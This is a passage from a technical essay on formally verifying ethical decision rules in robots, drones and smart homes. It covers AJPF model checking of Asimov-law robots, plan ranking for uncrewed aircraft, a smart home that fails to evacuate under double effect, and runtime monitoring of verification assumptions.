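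The number of inputs explains much of the difference. Three actions make three pairs, and the unconstrained environment chooses the results for each pair independently. Each law therefore has 3³ = 27 possible patterns of results instead of three, and each tie-breaker has 2³ = 8 instead of two. The total is

2 × 27³ × 8² = 2,519,424,

which is 11,664 times as many as for two actions.

AJPF is also slow for each state it explores. In the two-action check, it explored fewer than 30 states a second. In one of Dennis's examples, a program with two rescue robots, AJPF executed about 117 million Java instructions to explore 2,055 states, or about 57,000 instructions per state. The usual benefit of accepting this slowness is that AJPF checks the real program, but Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not get this benefit.

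### Comparisons that go round in a circle

The team's failed attempt to prove that the module always selects something used this property:

◇(B(r, current(a₁)) ∨ B(r, current(a₂)) ∨ B(r, current(a₃))).

It failed because the comparisons between three actions could form a cycle, leaving no action that beat both of the others. This can't happen with two actions, because the tie-breaker always makes one of them the winner.

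With three actions, such cycles are common in the unconstrained environment. For each pair, exactly half the possible results make the first action the overall winner, because swapping the names of the two actions reverses every result. The three pairs are independent, so all eight patterns of winners are equally common. Six have a best action, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A quarter of the inputs, or 629,856, therefore leave the module with nothing to select, and the search needs to find only one of them.

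To exclude these false alarms, Bremner and colleagues replaced the unconstrained environment with a constrained one, which makes two assumptions:

- The comparison for each measurement is transitive, which means that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c.
- The overall ranking is also transitive, and it is antisymmetric, which means that two different actions never beat each other.

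With these assumptions, AJPF proved in about three days that the module always selects one of the three actions. It also proved the First Law property in 64 hours, the Second in about 72.5 hours and the Third in 76 hours, exploring 1,708,076 states each time.

The second assumption comes close to assuming that the module always selects something, because if one action in every pair wins and there are no cycles, some action must beat all the others. AJPF's result shows only that the translated program finds this action and records it as the current task. The team used a separate, informal proof on paper to determine whether the robot's own comparisons can form a cycle.

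### Why the robot's comparisons cannot form a cycle

The proof in the supplementary material goes through the cases one by one. Replacing each measurement with a clipped value gives a shorter argument.

For the human's distance from danger, let v(a) be the distance under action a and let T be the threshold. The clipped value is

c(a) = min(v(a), T),

so every distance beyond the threshold counts as exactly T. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, 1.6 and 1.9 metres both become 1.5, while 0.5 stays 0.5. One action is then better than another exactly when its clipped value is larger. If both distances are good enough, both clipped values are T and the actions tie. If only one is good enough, its clipped value is T and the other is less. If neither is, clipping changes nothing and the larger distance wins. These are the three cases of the threshold rule.

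The same formula works for the robot's distance from danger. For its distance from the place it was ordered to go to, smaller values are better, so the clipped value is max(v(a), T) and the action with the smaller clipped value is preferred.

Transitivity follows because the clipped values are numbers. If c(a) is larger than c(b) and c(b) is larger than c(c′), then c(a) is larger than c(c′). Ties are also transitive, since two numbers that both equal a third are equal to each other. Each law therefore ranks the actions, with ties allowed.

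The overall ranking compares lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words, so the first entry that differs determines which list ranks higher. Each list starts with the clipped value for the human's safety, followed by the clipped values for the order and for the robot's safety, and ends with the walking distance or waiting time. The ranking has no cycles because dictionary order has none.

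The module would still select nothing if two actions were equal in every entry and both beat all the remaining actions, because neither would beat the other. Bremner and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no two actions ever share a value on any measurement, and they list removing the assumption as future work. The argument from clipped values shows that the assumption matters only for the tie-breakers, because equal distances in the first three entries count as ties. The assumption could fail in practice if, for example, the simulator gave a waiting time of zero to every action that isn't an interception.

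Cycles would be possible if the module instead treated two distances as tied whenever they differed by less than 30 cm. Suppose actions a, b and c leave the human 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres from danger, and the robot is safest under a and least safe under c. Then a beats b and b beats c, because in each pair the human's distances tie and the robot is safer under the first action. But c beats a, because it keeps the human 40 cm further from danger. These distances are realistic, and the module would select nothing because each action loses to another. The fixed threshold prevents such cycles because it is applied to each action separately, not to the difference between two actions.

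### How much the assumptions save

Three actions can form 13 rankings with ties. In six of them there are no ties, in six others two actions tie and the third is above or below both, and in one all three tie. Walking distance and waiting time have no ties, so each has six possible orders. An environment that returned only such rankings would have

2 × 13³ × 6² = 158,184

inputs, about a sixteenth of the unconstrained number.

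The team's assumptions, as worded, are looser, because transitivity alone allows six more patterns for each law, in which one action is better than another while the third ties with both. Unlike a threshold, a 30 cm margin could produce these patterns. Allowing 19 patterns per law would give 493,848 inputs, or 457,572 after excluding those with a cycle in the overall ranking.

| Actions | Results the environment may return | Inputs (calculated) | States (reported) | Time per property |
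|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | 216 | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | any | 2,519,424 | none | stopped after a week |
| 3 | those that fit the team's assumptions | 457,572 | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |
| 3 | rankings with ties | 158,184 | not tried | not tried |

The program passes through several states while it processes one input, so the number of states differs from the number of inputs. But if the checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, building the threshold rules into the environment could have reduced it from three days to about one.

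Bremner and colleagues consider three actions sufficient because their planner generates three interception points. In the rescue trials, however, the module compared these points together with the two original actions, which makes five. By then the robot has predicted that both original actions leave the human too close to danger, so they lose to any interception that is good enough, but not necessarily to one that isn't. Five actions can form 541 rankings with ties and 120 without. Even with only consistent comparisons, an environment for five actions would have

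2 × 541³ × 120² ≈ 4.6 trillion

inputs. AJPF processed about two inputs a second in the three-action check, and at that speed the search would take more than 70,000 years. For the five actions that the robot actually compared, the evidence that it obeys the ranking is therefore the pairwise argument on paper, together with a search that covered the same rules for two and three actions.

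## Turning an ethical rule into a property that can be checked

A model checker needs a formula, but nobody can write one for the obvious property of an ethical decision module, "the module always does the right thing", because people disagree about what the right thing is. In the best known of the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problems, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher point out that many such problems have no generally accepted answer, and that people's answers shift with small changes in how the problem is presented. If nobody can name the correct output for a given input, an engineer has nothing to compare the module's output with.

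They propose two kinds of property that can be written down all the same:

- The module applies its ethical theory correctly. If the theory ranks options, this usually means that the module always chooses the least bad one.
- The module does the agreed thing in chosen scenarios, such as evacuating a burning house.

Checking that a module applies its theory requires no agreement about ethics, because the theory determines the correct answer. For example, the properties that AJPF proved about Asimov's laws on the NAO robots would hold even if the laws were bad. Checking the module's choices in specific scenarios does require agreement, but people who disagree about trolley problems can usually agree about cases such as a burning house. Dennis and Fisher compare these two kinds of check to the engineering distinction between verification (did we build the system correctly?) and validation (did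 we build the correct system?).

### An aircraft that ranks its plans

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe ETHAN, a BDI language for programming an uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that already comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations that bind human pilots. It uses ethical reasoning only when it has no plan for its current goal or its plans have failed. It then requests new plans from a separate route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. In the prototype, this planner returned fixed answers for each scenario.

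Dennis and Fisher define an ethical principle Eφ to mean that the agent considers it unethical to cause φ to be false or to allow it to become false. For example, if φ is "nobody is harmed", Eφ is the principle of not harming people. They define an ethical policy as a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them by how bad it is to violate them. The ranking must cover every pair of principles, but it allows ties.

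General principles like these must be translated into concrete terms for each situation. Moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but do no harm when it is in the air. ETHAN therefore stores a separate list of concrete concerns for each phase of flight and ranks them, with higher numbers for worse violations.

To compare two plans, the agent in effect counts the violations at each rank, starting from the highest, and stops at the first rank where the counts differ. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is the more ethical one. A violation either occurs or doesn't, regardless of severity, so a scratched wing counts the same as a wrecked aircraft.

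In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area to the right.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), collision with a person (3) |
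| Continue | collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The worst violation has rank 2 if the aircraft turns left, 3 if it turns right and 4 if it continues straight ahead, so it turns left. The number of violations matters only between concerns of equal rank, so the aircraft turns left even though continuing would violate one concern instead of two.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) still compares actions this way, in a short C program intended for the development of language models. In its first example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100), while lying would violate truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher without needing a written exception to truthfulness. If two actions have the same number of violations at every level, the program reports that its ethical model doesn't decide between them.

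### What AJPF verified about the aircraft

The verification of ETHAN used a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, which the agent tries first. If the intruder keeps coming, the planner produces three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk and might also break a low-flying rule (rank 2) and hit something on the ground (rank 3). The agent therefore turns left, and if that fails too, it returns to base.

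AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. With φ₃ for hitting something on the ground and φ₄ for hitting an aircraft, the third is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄)).

Whenever the selected plan risks hitting something on the ground, every plan the agent hasn't yet tried risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

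The four properties do not capture the whole ranking. They would still hold if the agent, after failing to turn left, made an emergency landing without first trying to return to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. But the landing adds two further violations. Dennis and colleagues mention that more properties of the same form could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), reports that result, with the qualification that the agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs".

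A more general check leaves the plans unspecified. The environment assigns every combination of violated concerns to the plans, and the checker tests whether the agent always selects the least unethical plan. Dennis lists this as one of three ways to vary the aircraft's inputs. Three plans and four concerns would give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, few enough for AJPF to search.

Even this check assumes that the policy is correct. In the conference paper, the program listing for the brake-failure scenario reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 to a collision with a manned aircraft. The text gives them in the correct order, so this is probably a slip in preparing the paper. But an aircraft that used the ranks in the listing would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, because that plan's worst violation would have rank 1 and the worst violation of either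 turn would have rank 4. A proof that the aircraft always chooses the least unethical plan under its policy would still succeed, because the aircraft would be applying that policy correctly.

Scenarios can expose such a mistake. In another example, the aircraft has to make an emergency landing and has up to four options: an empty field, a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines and an empty public road. The policy ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The checker tried every combination of available options (15, if at least one is always available). One property it checked was that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

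That property would not reveal reversed ranks, because landing in an empty field violates nothing, so it is the best option under any ranking. An engineer would also need to check that the aircraft lands among people only if it has no other option. With the ranks reversed, the aircraft would land among people instead of on the road, and the checker would return a counterexample. So a scenario helps find mistakes in a policy only if the policy's order affects the result.

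### A smart home whose values change

A fixed ranking suits an aircraft better than a home, where the same outcome can be good in the evening and worthless at night. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues address this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* with Juno, a system that combines a BDI agent with HERA, an existing program that can judge actions by several ethical theories. HERA works from a model that lists the possible actions, the background facts, the consequences, and the mechanisms that determine when each consequence occurs. The model also gives each consequence a numeric utility, positive for good consequences and negative for bad ones.

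Juno changes these numbers according to context. Each context has a guard, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to the default model that apply whenever the guard is true. In the paper's example, an agent checks the lights every ten minutes and turns them off if the total utility of doing so is above 0. Having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep.

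In the evening, turning off the lights scores 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent leaves them on. At night, turning them off scores 1, so the agent does so. The agent also turns them off during the day, because people can see by daylight and the bad consequence, valued at −10, never occurs.

The main case study is a home that can turn on the lights, turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet, or evacuate everyone in a fire. AJPF explored every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. It proved the property

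□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)),

where D means that the agent has attempted an action. Whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The formula doesn't mention whether anyone gets out. Nor does it forbid evacuations at other times, so a home that ordered everybody into the street every ten minutes would pass.

The property held under two ethical theories. The utilitarian version adds up the utilities of all of each action's consequences and picks the action with the highest total. The Kantian version follows Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. HERA translates this to mean that if an action achieves its goal by affecting a person, that person must also benefit from one of the action's goals. The home may therefore turn on the console to let a parent wrap Christmas presents, because that benefits the children, but not to let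 the parent watch television.

This Kantian rule can only veto actions. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights. The team therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions. The proof for the Kantian home applies to the rule and the reasoner together, since a random choice among permitted actions could repeatedly fail to select evacuation.

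Dennis and colleagues expect residents to adjust the values themselves, for instance when they change their minds about screen time. Trial and error may be good enough for setting rules about games consoles, but it is too dangerous for fire safety. In one of the paper's examples, people's safety is worth 50. If a parent gave quiet children a value of 60, a home that uses utilitarian reasoning could turn on the console during a fire and leave everyone inside. Repeating the check after the change would produce that situation as a counterexample before a real fire.

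### The house that would not evacuate

Another version of the home, which used the principle of double effect, did fail. This principle comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the home would always evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day and other background facts, but found that it would not do so at night.

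In the printed model, the lights are on if the home turns them on. If the lights are on or it is daylight, people can see. If they can see and the home attempts an evacuation, they leave. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house. People being safe has a utility of 10, and the lights being on has a utility of −1 because they use electricity. The model lists no other utilities, so the calculation below treats them as 0.

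The model also records what each action is intended to achieve. Attempting an evacuation is meant to make people leave, and turning on the lights is meant to make the lights be on. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least 0.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
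4. No negative consequence is the means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

For condition 4, HERA uses a "but-for" test of causation. One fact causes another if both are true and switching the first to false would make the second false.

The home has four options during a fire at night. The table lists the combination of turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation as a single action with the intended consequences of both.

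| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and evacuation | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass (9) |
| Evacuation only | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail (0) |
| Lights only | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail (−1) |
| Neither | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail (0) |

Only the first option would get anybody out, and it fails three conditions. It fails condition 2 because the lights being on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1. It fails condition 3 because the only other intended consequence, people leaving, has a utility of 0, so neither is positive. People's safety has a utility of 10, but the model doesn't list it as intended. The option fails condition 4 because the lights being on is a negative consequence that serves as the means to a positive one. Without the lights, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe.

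No option is permissible, and in that case Juno's default is to do nothing.

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4 alone. In the printed model, condition 3 would stop the home from evacuating people even in daylight, when it doesn't need the lights. They describe the printed model as simplified, so the full program may list people's safety as an intended consequence.

Changing the bad value from −1 to −0.001, or raising the value of safety to a million, would leave all three failures in place, because conditions 2 and 4 depend only on whether a utility is positive or negative. Under the utilitarian theory, the home evacuates with the same numbers, because lights and evacuation together score 9 and no other option scores above 0.

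Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights then have a utility of 0, and the −1 belongs to the electricity use, which doesn't help anyone escape. This fixes conditions 2 and 4, but condition 3 still fails on the printed model until someone adds people's safety to the intended consequences of evacuating.

The utilities are constants, so they add no states to the search, and the checker only has to vary background facts such as fire and daylight.

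Juno looks only one action ahead, so the home has to evaluate the lights and the evacuation together. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) formalised the double effect, utilitarian, deontological and do-no-harm principles for whole plans, so that a program can evaluate a sequence of steps.

### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions

An ethical rule can also be a plain duty or prohibition, with no ranks or utilities. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, writes Oφ for "φ is obligatory" and Pφ for "φ is permitted". φ is forbidden when its negation is obligatory, written O¬φ. Oφ can be true while φ is false, so a logician can describe a broken duty, which the temporal operators alone cannot do.

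In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith label the moves of an uncrewed aircraft on its way to take-off. Moving forward is permitted, turning into an obstacle is forbidden, and taking off is obligatory if the way is clear. Distances come in six steps from 0 to 250 metres, which keeps the model finite. An algorithm then replaces every forbidden transition with one that leaves the aircraft where it is. With between 3 and 40 obstacles, the model checker NuSMV checked each of six queries about the resulting model in less than an eighth of a second.

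Because the algorithm removes forbidden moves before the check begins, no path in the model can violate the prohibitions. The check can still show whether the remaining moves let the aircraft do anything useful. The first query tests whether the aircraft takes off on at least one path. If there is no such path, the prohibitions have prevented takeoff, but even if there is one, the aircraft might not follow it. Testing the duty to take off would require a query about every path with a clear way ahead, and none of the six queries concerns a duty. Each new obstacle extends the route without multiplying the states, so the check's speed is also less impressive than it looks.

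In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) combine deontic and temporal operators in a single logic and apply it to records from a loan approval system and from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They use the solver Z3 to test whether the recorded decisions are consistent with a formula, which they stress isn't full temporal model checking. COMPAS failed three of their five properties and the loan system failed two of five.

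Some of these failures come from the formulas. One COMPAS rule forbids labelling people as reoffenders on the basis of sensitive attributes, and Priya and Rao write it as

¬P(η → σ).

In the data, η means that a defendant is African-American, and σ means that the defendant's risk score is at least 5 out of 10. Forbidding a statement makes its negation obligatory, so forbidding "if η then σ" requires "η and not σ". The property applies to every person in the data, so it requires every defendant to be African-American and to have a score below 5. No realistic set of records could satisfy that, however fair the scores were, so this failure is not evidence that COMPAS is biased, though it may well be.

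Their loan property for equal treatment is much closer to the rule it expresses. It requires that any two applicants with similar incomes and credit scores receive the same decision. A violation is a pair of applicants whose records anyone can inspect. The two may still differ in a relevant way that the formula omits, such as occupation.

Other researchers have designed rule formats that non-logicians can read. SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, have the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true". In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) turn such rules into executable models. They add response delays, which AJPF's "eventually" cannot express, and a clause that suspends a rule temporarily. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforce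 the rules while a system runs, with firefighting drones as their example, and let operators add or remove rules.

### Whether sign-off makes the proof unnecessary

One objection to verifying an explicit ethical policy is that the people it affects can read it and confirm that it reflects their values. The system would then be correct by construction, and Dennis asks in her slides what would be left to prove.

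One answer is that people sign off the policy and not the program, which may still apply it wrongly.

Dennis and Fisher answer with the example of the house that failed to evacuate its occupants. Each line of its model looks reasonable. Electricity costs money, people need light to find the door, and safety is worth far more than a light bulb. The error comes from how these lines interact with the five conditions. Dennis and Fisher missed it because they hadn't fully understood the conditions, and they doubt that people without training in logic would have done better, even with the model translated into ordinary English.

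Drechsler and Plump's table of properties can mislead in a similar way. It gives protection of life a priority of 100, the highest on the list. Non-discrimination has a priority of 80 in their code, but the code also marks it as a strict rule, and the program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if another action doesn't. If the program has to choose, it therefore endangers a life rather than discriminate. Drechsler and Plump offer the ranking only as an illustration, and some people might defend that choice. But a person who approved the table after glancing at the numbers would probably expect the opposite, and testing a scenario in which the two properties conflict would reveal the program's actual behavior.

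The objection is partly right, because scenario properties also need approval. AJPF cannot derive the rule that a house should evacuate its residents in a fire, so someone has to write it as a formula. However, people are better placed to approve a result than the mechanism that produces it. A resident with no opinion about whether a negative consequence may be the means to a positive one will still have a firm opinion about whether the house should evacuate them in a fire.

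A counterexample also doesn't determine what should change. The Juno team could have altered the −1, moved it to another consequence or given up double effect, and at first they couldn't agree on a solution. More careful interviews with the residents might have settled the matter earlier, but Dennis and Fisher note that this isn't always possible, since some systems may learn their users' values after installation. They suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck the rules against a set of standard scenarios after each change, and alert someone if a user's preferences conflict with them.

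## What the proof leaves unproved

AJPF's proof that the NAO robots' module follows Asimov's laws covers one step in a process that begins with cameras and ends with a robot walking. Bremner and colleagues write that such a proof can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, but the robot can still let someone come to harm if a measurement or prediction is wrong.

### One decision, from the cameras to the legs

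In the rescue trial, a NAO robot played a human heading toward a dangerous object, and a second robot intercepted it. The table shows how the second robot made one of its decisions.

| Step | What could go wrong | Covered by AJPF's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tell the robot which object is dangerous | they name the wrong object | no |
| Four cameras locate both robots 30 times a second | positions are wrong or late | no |
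| The robot infers where the human is going | she changes her mind | no |
| The simulator predicts the result of each task | walking times are wrong | no |
| The agent calls the planner, which adds three interception points | the call never comes, or no point is any use | no |
| Python functions compare the tasks | a threshold is wrong or a sign reversed | no |
| The module selects a task | it applies the laws in the wrong order | yes, for the translated model |
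| The movement layer walks the robot to its target | the robot falls or arrives late | no |

The robot cannot perceive danger itself. If the researchers had named the wrong object as dangerous, the robot would have stopped the human on her way to safety, and every property AJPF proved would still have held.

The simulator makes four assumptions about the human: she walks in a straight line, her destination is one of the objects, she doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and she stops when the robot comes within half a metre. All four fitted the trials because the team had programmed the second NAO to behave roughly this way. A real person might step round the robot and carry on. The simulator would still predict that intercepting her keeps her well away from danger, so the module, choosing correctly from the predicted outcomes, would select a rescue that doesn't work. Bremner and colleagues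 acknowledge that a robot closer to real use would need a better model of how people decide where to go.

The properties also compare the selected task only with the others in the given list, so they hold even if no task in the list would save the human. The engine that AJPF checked contains only the two rules that select a task, not the rule that calls the planner. If the planner rule never fired, the robot would still satisfy the properties when choosing between two tasks that both leave the human in danger.

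Even the one "yes" in the table depends on the translation from Python to Java. With two tasks there are only 216 possible inputs, so an engineer could run the Python module on all of them and compare its selections with the model's. Bremner and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They suggest running their library in Jython, a version of Python for the Java virtual machine, which would let an adapted AJPF execute the agent's own code. The result would then no longer depend on the translation, but the other seven rows would not change.

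### Where the danger line falls

Bremner and colleagues point out that a robot's thresholds are part of its ethics. Suppose the human has given no order and the robot can stop her early or late. If it stops her early, it has to stand between her and the danger.

| Action | Human from danger | Robot from danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop her early | 1.6 m | 1.1 m |
| Stop her late | 1.4 m | 1.8 m |

With both danger thresholds at 1.5 metres, only an early stop leaves the human far enough away, so the robot stops her early and accepts the greater danger to itself. If an engineer lowers only the human's threshold, to 1.3 metres, a late stop also leaves her far enough away. The robot then chooses the safer action for itself and stops her late. The choice changes when the threshold passes 1.4 metres, her distance after a late stop. The laws and their order are unchanged, but the robot no longer takes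 the greater risk to keep her 20 cm further away.

AJPF's proof holds for any threshold, so it would hold even for a threshold of zero, at which every distance counts as far enough. All tasks would then tie on the human's safety, the agent would never call the planner, and the robot would never rescue anyone. The robot would still satisfy the First Law property, which requires only that no other task be better for the human's safety.

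In the first four trials, a robot counted as being in danger within 1 metre of the dangerous object, and the team added half a metre to allow for mistakes in the simulation, which gave the 1.5-metre threshold. For the fifth trial, the team redefined danger as being within half a metre, which reduced the threshold to 1 metre. Fitting the definition to the size of the arena was reasonable in a laboratory, but it is an odd way to decide how close a person may come to harm. Both robots also stopped automatically about half a metre from any object, so under the new definition the "human" would have stopped at the edge of the danger zone without any help.

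Bremner and colleagues argue that clearly labelled thresholds let people see their effect. Labels make the number 1.5 easy to find in the program, but someone still has to work through cases like the one above to learn what the number does, and preferably show those cases to the people the robot is meant to protect.

### A definition printed back to front

The reversed inequality signs in the paper's definition of "better than" are a small example of a mistake that AJPF could not have found. With v for the human's distance from danger, T for the threshold and a ≺ₕ b for "a is better than b", the definition in the accepted manuscript amounts to this:

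a ≺ₕ b if v(a) < T < v(b), or v(a) < v(b) < T.

If the threshold is 1.5 metres and two tasks leave the human 0.5 and 2 metres from danger, the second task is better according to the paper's explanation in words, but the first is better according to its formula. The definition has the same fault for the other two laws, so it would also favour tasks that disobey orders and tasks that endanger the robot.

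The supplementary material introduces the relation in the direction given by the explanation, but one of its proofs uses the direction given by the formula. That proof shows that if two tasks tie and a third is better than one of them, the third is also better than the other. The statement is true in either direction, because reversing a ranking preserves its ties and creates no cycles. The team could therefore complete the proof without noticing that the sign was wrong.

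The mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula, not in the robot. In the self-preservation trial, the formula would have sent the robot to the dangerous object, but the robot went to the safe one.

AJPF takes the results of the comparisons as given, so a robot whose code contained the mistake would still pass the check. With three tasks, AJPF would even prove that the module always selects something. The first physical trial would expose the mistake, as would a test that calls the comparison function once with 0.5 and 2 metres.

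### Separate evidence for each link

The usual reply to these gaps is that one method need not cover the whole chain. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher propose an ethical arbiter that applies explicit rules to evidence from several separate reasoners. Engineers can then examine the ranking and the evidence by different means. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* discusses how to combine a proof about an agent with proofs about the system's other components.

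For the NAO robot, such an argument might have four premises:

1. The comparison functions apply the 1.5-metre threshold correctly.
2. At least one available task has a predicted distance of more than 1.5 metres between the human and the danger.
3. The module follows its ranking.
4. The human's actual distance from danger is never more than half a metre less than the predicted distance.

The first three premises imply that the selected task also has a predicted distance of more than 1.5 metres, because otherwise another task would have been selected. Adding the fourth premise implies that the human stays more than 1 metre from the danger. Unlike any of AJPF's properties, this conclusion is about the person.

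AJPF supports only the third premise. An engineer can test or prove the first, since it concerns a few lines of arithmetic. The second depends on the room and the planner, and fails whenever the human is already too close to the danger to be saved. Most of the difficulty is in the fourth, which covers the combined error in tracking, prediction and walking. That error depends on how people behave. Bremner and colleagues allowed half a metre for it but do not report the largest error they saw.

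If a robot recognises objects with a neural network, the network is also hard to verify, because such networks are large and usually lack a specification. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derive assumptions about the network under which the whole system is safe. Engineers can then test the network against those assumptions.

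### Monitoring the assumptions

An assumption that nobody can prove in advance may still be easy to check while the system runs. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a cruise control agent that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. An unconstrained verification environment supplies all 16 combinations. Ferrando and colleagues assume that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves ten combinations.

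Their method derives both the proof and a check on its assumptions from one description:

1. The engineer writes the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that defines which sequences of events can occur. The events are beliefs appearing or disappearing and actions by the agent.
2. A program turns the trace expression into a verification environment that supplies only the permitted combinations.
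3. AJPF tries to prove the property in this environment.
4. If it succeeds, the same trace expression goes into a runtime monitor, a program that receives each event as the real or simulated car runs.
5. The monitor keeps a record of what may happen next. After "driver accelerates" appears, for example, "driver brakes" may not appear until "driver accelerates" has gone. If an event fits, the monitor updates its record. If not, it reports a violation.

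If testing reveals a violated assumption, the engineer should correct the assumption and repeat the proof. A violation on the road means the car has left the conditions the proof covers, so the system should hand over to a person or a failsafe, or reassess whether it is safe to continue.

They checked that once the car has believed the situation to be safe, it will always eventually either believe this again or be braking. AJPF needed 4,906 states and about half an hour in the unconstrained environment, and 1,677 states and a little over eight minutes with the two assumptions.

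Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that the car no longer overrides its driver. The property became false in the unconstrained environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation stops the car from ever braking. AJPF still proved the property under the assumptions. When they ran the program in a motorway simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor reported a violation when the unsafe acceleration occurred but did nothing to prevent the crash, and a warning at that point may come too late for anyone else to prevent it.

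The monitor receives beliefs and actions, not the state of the road. If a faulty sensor indicates that it is safe to accelerate, the resulting belief breaks no rule and the monitor reports no violation. Ferrando and colleagues note that violations are not always dangerous, since a driver who touches both pedals may come to no harm.

They also leave for later a proof that the generated environment matches the trace expression. Such a proof seems to be needed, because their formula, as printed, requires exactly one event from each pair that cannot occur together. The driver would then always be pressing one of the pedals, although the trace expression lets her press neither, and only four combinations would remain instead of ten. If the program follows the printed formula, the proof does not cover a coasting car, and the monitor will not report it.

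Bremner and colleagues mention this method as a way to check the assumptions in their three-task proof, but they don't report using it on their robot. The cruise control template would first need extending, because it excludes pairs of events and a cycle among three tasks involves three comparisons at once. A monitor on the NAO robot could also detect two tasks with the same waiting time, which the proof assumes never happens.

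### Proof, simulation and physical trials together

Recent projects combine several of these methods on one machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that discussed eleven case studies. In one, a spacecraft has to find a place to grip a piece of debris, grasp it and pull it in without a collision. The engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning in time. They verified the system with Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, and attached monitors to the running software. The monitors detected faults that the engineers introduced deliberately. Trials on a physical testbed showed that some requirements that seemed to be satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware, which the other methods had not revealed.

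In another case study, a robot hands table legs to a person assembling a table. Before the handover, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure all have to be right. The engineers applied formal verification and simulation-based testing, among other techniques, to this task so that each could corroborate the others. When two methods disagree, at least one of the models behind them is wrong. The e-puck's grid probabilities and arena results had already disagreed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a proof and a simulation can share a false assumption about how people move.

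Monitors can also check the numbers that AJPF leaves out. In a simulated warehouse, engineers used one to check the distance between a moving gantry robot and a human operator against limits from safety standards. A similar monitor for an ethical decision module could compare the human's measured distance from danger with the simulator's prediction and report any error above half a metre. This would test the fourth premise of the NAO argument every time the robot moved.

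Farrell and colleagues nevertheless describe assuring autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. Part of the difficulty is that engineers often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in operation, as Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. This produces fragmented arguments that cannot adapt when the system changes. Lowering the thresholds in the NAO robot's fifth trial was such a change. AJPF's proof still held, but any argument that the human stays more than 1 metre from danger no longer did, because a threshold of 1 metre with the same allowance for error guarantees only half a metre.

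## Checking numeric and learned decision rules directly

The state spaces in the earlier examples grew because AJPF checks every input value separately. Other tools represent a whole range of distances as one formula, so verification can handle numeric values even when there are too many to check one by one. Bremner and colleagues' objection to numeric scores was correct for their own tool. Several other methods can prove properties of scores directly, though each has its own drawbacks.

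### Formulas that cover every distance

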